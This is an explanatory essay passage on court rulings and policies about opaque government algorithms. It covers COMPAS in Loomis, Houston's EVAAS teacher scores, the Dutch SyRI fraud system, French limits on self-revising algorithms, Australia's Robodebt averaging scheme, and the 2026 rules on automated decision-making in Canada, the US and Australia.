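- The report listed 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times, and he could correct any that were wrong.
- He and the judge had the same report, and he could argue that other facts showed the scores to be inaccurate.
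- The judge had independent reasons, and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

Checking the answers protects a defendant only against wrong data. Loomis could confirm the 12 arrests but could not learn whether they had raised his score by one point or five. The state thought COMPAS used his sex to compare him with other men, while Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor. The court approved the use of sex because it made the scores more accurate, but did not find out which side was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The lawyers had been able to answer few of the judges' questions about it, and the court had refused a brief from the company that made it.

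The court did restrict the use of the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether or for how long to imprison someone, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. This distinction is hard to apply, since an offender whom the judge considers too dangerous for supervision will usually go to prison. Reports must also include warnings that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies suggest they overstate the risk of minority offenders, that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing. These warnings give a judge reason to be cautious about the scores, but no way to check whether a particular offender's score is accurate.

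In Burrell's terms, this opacity came from secrecy, so the court could have reduced it without better science, for example by asking for an expert to examine the program in confidence. Abrahamson also cited a study in which a model with four factors (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed just as well as COMPAS. A model that simple could appear in full in a report.

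*Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argues that the court failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, 2017). This left the constitutional question open for other states, because declining to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits.

### Scores that nobody could check

Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS to identify ineffective teachers. It compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. In simplified form, the rating was

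index = (pupils' average progress − state average) ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the difference is. An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five groups. Suppose a teacher's pupils progressed by 4 points less than average, with a standard error of 2. Her index is exactly −2, which puts her in the second-lowest group. If a data-entry mistake increased the gap to 4.1 points, her index would be −2.05 and she would drop into the lowest group. She could then lose her job, because the district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

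SAS, the company that produced the scores, kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not check the results. An expert for the teachers had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district would not promptly correct a mistake even if someone found one, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

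Nine teachers and their union sued the district in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas applied the rule that a teacher facing dismissal must learn the reason in enough detail to show any error. Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and a general description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. Smith held that a general description of EVAAS was inadequate for the same reason. The district replied that a score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith did not believe that an officer could freely ignore the score, since the district used it to define ineffectiveness. In the Loomis case,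 by contrast, the judge had given other grounds for the sentence.

The teachers lost their other claims, including one that the scores were irrational. One of their own experts accepted that fairly good evidence linked the scores to teachers' effect on test results, and the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". EVAAS therefore passed a lenient test of its general results, but the teachers could still pursue their claim that it denied them a way to check their scores.

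Smith refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, but the two sides settled in October 2017, so he never finally decided whether the district had broken the law. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. SAS kept its trade secrets. In Smith's view, an authority that cannot reconcile a secret program with due process has to change its policy, but the company does not have to publish its code.

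Publishing the code would not have been enough for teachers to check their scores. Each score depended on the test results of other teachers' pupils, so a teacher would have needed those results too, and the pupils have a claim to privacy. An independent auditor with full access could have checked the scores more easily. Smith pointed out that most states have quality standards for drug testing, but nothing similar existed for teacher ratings.

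### A fraud detector that the judges could not examine

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined records from several agencies, covering up to 17 categories of data. The software gave points for signs of possible fraud, more for unusual ones, and flagged anyone whose total passed a threshold. The government's examples included a bank balance that grew very quickly in a year, and someone who had several lock-up garages and registered several vehicles in a short time. Analysts reviewed the matches and issued risk reports, which agencies could use for up to 20 months. The law did not require anyone to tell the people concerned.

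Civil liberties groups argued that SyRI used deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. The government called it a simple decision tree, but withheld the model and its indicators so that people could not change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) therefore could not check which description was right. It assumed that the government was not using deep learning at the time, but found that the law would allow it to do so.

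The court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud justified some intrusion. But someone with a good reason for having three garages could not defend herself against a report she did not know existed. Nobody could check whether the model associated fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, which was a particular concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court also objected that the law allowed too much data to be used and required no independent review before each project.

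The government had to show that SyRI's intrusion on privacy was proportionate, and it could not do so while keeping the model secret. The judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated or made many mistakes. NIST is right that an unmeasured risk may be small, but a government still has to justify what it does.

Even so, the ruling does not ban secret models. The court objected that the model was not open to scrutiny "or at least" covered by further legal safeguards, so a system that independent experts could inspect might be lawful. The court also refused to order the government to publish its models. As in Houston, the model was opaque because it was secret, so nobody outside the government could tell whether it was also too complex to understand.

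### Algorithms that revise their own rules

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council came closer to ruling out a type of model. It was reviewing a law that lets authorities make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The Council upheld the law, relying on these conditions:

1. The authority must state that it used an algorithm, and explain its main features on request.
2. If the authority cannot explain how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by that algorithm alone.
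3. The person can appeal to the authority, which may not rely solely on the algorithm in its answer. She can also go to court, and the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
4. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.
5. The authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied to her.

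The Council concluded from the last condition that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

These conditions partly treat opacity as disqualifying, since nobody has to show that the algorithm makes mistakes. The condition on secrecy would prevent a French authority from deciding solely by a tool like COMPAS or EVAAS. But the bar on self-revising algorithms is mainly about control. Suppose a benefits office uses a formula with three factors, and the software recalculates their weights every night. Anyone can read the updated formula, but the office may not decide by it alone unless someone approves the changes. The bar does not exclude a neural network that stays fixed after training, but the office would still have to explain its results in detail, and a single counterfactual might not be enough.

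The emphasis is on control because the power to make rules belongs to public authorities. The Council accepted the law partly because an algorithm could apply only rules and criteria that the authority had set in advance. All these conditions concern decisions made by an algorithm alone, so an authority has more freedom if an official makes the final decision.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) explains a later case about the algorithms that French universities use to help assess applicants. The Council let universities keep details of their deliberations confidential, but required each one to publish its criteria afterwards and state how far it had used algorithms.

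### Robodebt

Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation using the example of an Australian program, known as Robodebt, that averaged people's yearly income. Its formula was a single division that anyone could read.

The seasonal worker in the earlier example earns $26,000 in half a year, but the program treats her as earning $1,000 every fortnight. Suppose, with invented benefit rules, that a person without work receives $500 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. In the half-year without work, she correctly claims the full $500 each fortnight. With an income of $1,000, she would have been entitled to only $50, so the program calculates a debt of $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850, although she owes nothing.

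At least 450,000 people received incorrect debt assessments, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). Santow and Sacher (2026) write that addressing the injustice cost taxpayers about $2 billion, and that the scheme caused great stress and in some cases contributed to self-harm. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, found that the scheme had been unlawful.

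A readable model was not enough to protect people, because officials could see the formula and used it anyway. The debt notices did not make the averaging clear to the people who received them. A sentence such as "We assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight" would have shown the seasonal worker what was wrong. She might still have struggled to prove the error, since the government expected people to produce payslips from years earlier.

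Requiring the government to show a legal basis for the calculation would have gone further. Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, and no provision let the government use an average instead. Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that cast doubt on the method, so the requirement would have helped only if someone independent had enforced it. Testing the results would also have worked. Before sending any notices, the department could have compared a few hundred of the calculated debts with people's payslips.

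In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against these rulings nor stopped the program, and because the tribunal did not publish them, other people could not rely on them. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case. Correcting one person's debt on appeal does little for everyone else unless the authority also has to correct the rule.

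### Present rules for government agencies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, requires federal departments to assess a system before they use it and assign it to one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, and anyone refused a benefit must receive an explanation that includes the main factors. When a department licenses a company's software, it must keep the right to inspect and test it, a right Houston's school district lacked. Departments must also consult their lawyers when they start planning a system. However, the directive is an internal government policy, and officials can disregard legal advice, as they did in Robodebt.

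American federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or access to services. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal to a person. The 2024 memorandum it replaced also required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. The new one omits this from its minimum practices and lets agencies waive a practice in particular cases. Agencies must still provide due process and, under an older statute, briefly state their grounds when they deny a written application. The American approach to AI thus relies more on testing and appeals than the Canadian one, which emphasizes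 explanation.

| | What the person receives | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, high-impact systems | Explanation with any refusal | A person makes the final decision |
| United States, 2025 memorandum | An appeal where appropriate, but no general right to an explanation | Oversight suited to the risk |
| France, decisions by algorithm alone | Notice, and an explanation on request | Required on appeal |
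| Australia | Depends on the law behind the decision | Depends on the law behind the decision |

Australia has no general law on automated decisions, although a 1977 act lets people ask for written reasons for many federal decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of legislation that authorised automated decisions, some without any safeguards. The Royal Commission had recommended a consistent legal framework and a body to audit automated systems. The government accepted all 56 of its recommendations at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In July 2026 it was still planning the framework, as Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reports.

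Some smaller changes have come sooner. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, states that legislation must expressly authorise a system before it can make an administrative decision. The note adds that Senate committees examine whether a proposed law would let software make decisions that call for judgement. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies. These descriptions will cover the systems in general but will not explain individual results.

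In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would go much further. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and would generally prohibit agencies from automating discretionary judgements. According to Chaney's page, the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards.

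Meanwhile, agencies have continued to automate. Since November 2025 a tool has decided how much funding older people qualify for, using information that human assessors collect. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government Ombudsman has been examining complaints about the tool. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that parliament passed a bill on the national disability insurance scheme in August 2026. Santow and Sacher had criticised the bill in June for allowing automated decisions with few safeguards.

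An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) objects that people who challenge such decisions can only get a new assessment, after which the system decides again. This kind of review can correct wrong information about a person but not a wrong rule. If Robodebt's reviewers had only been able to rerun the program, it would have calculated the seasonal worker's debt as $5,850 every time.
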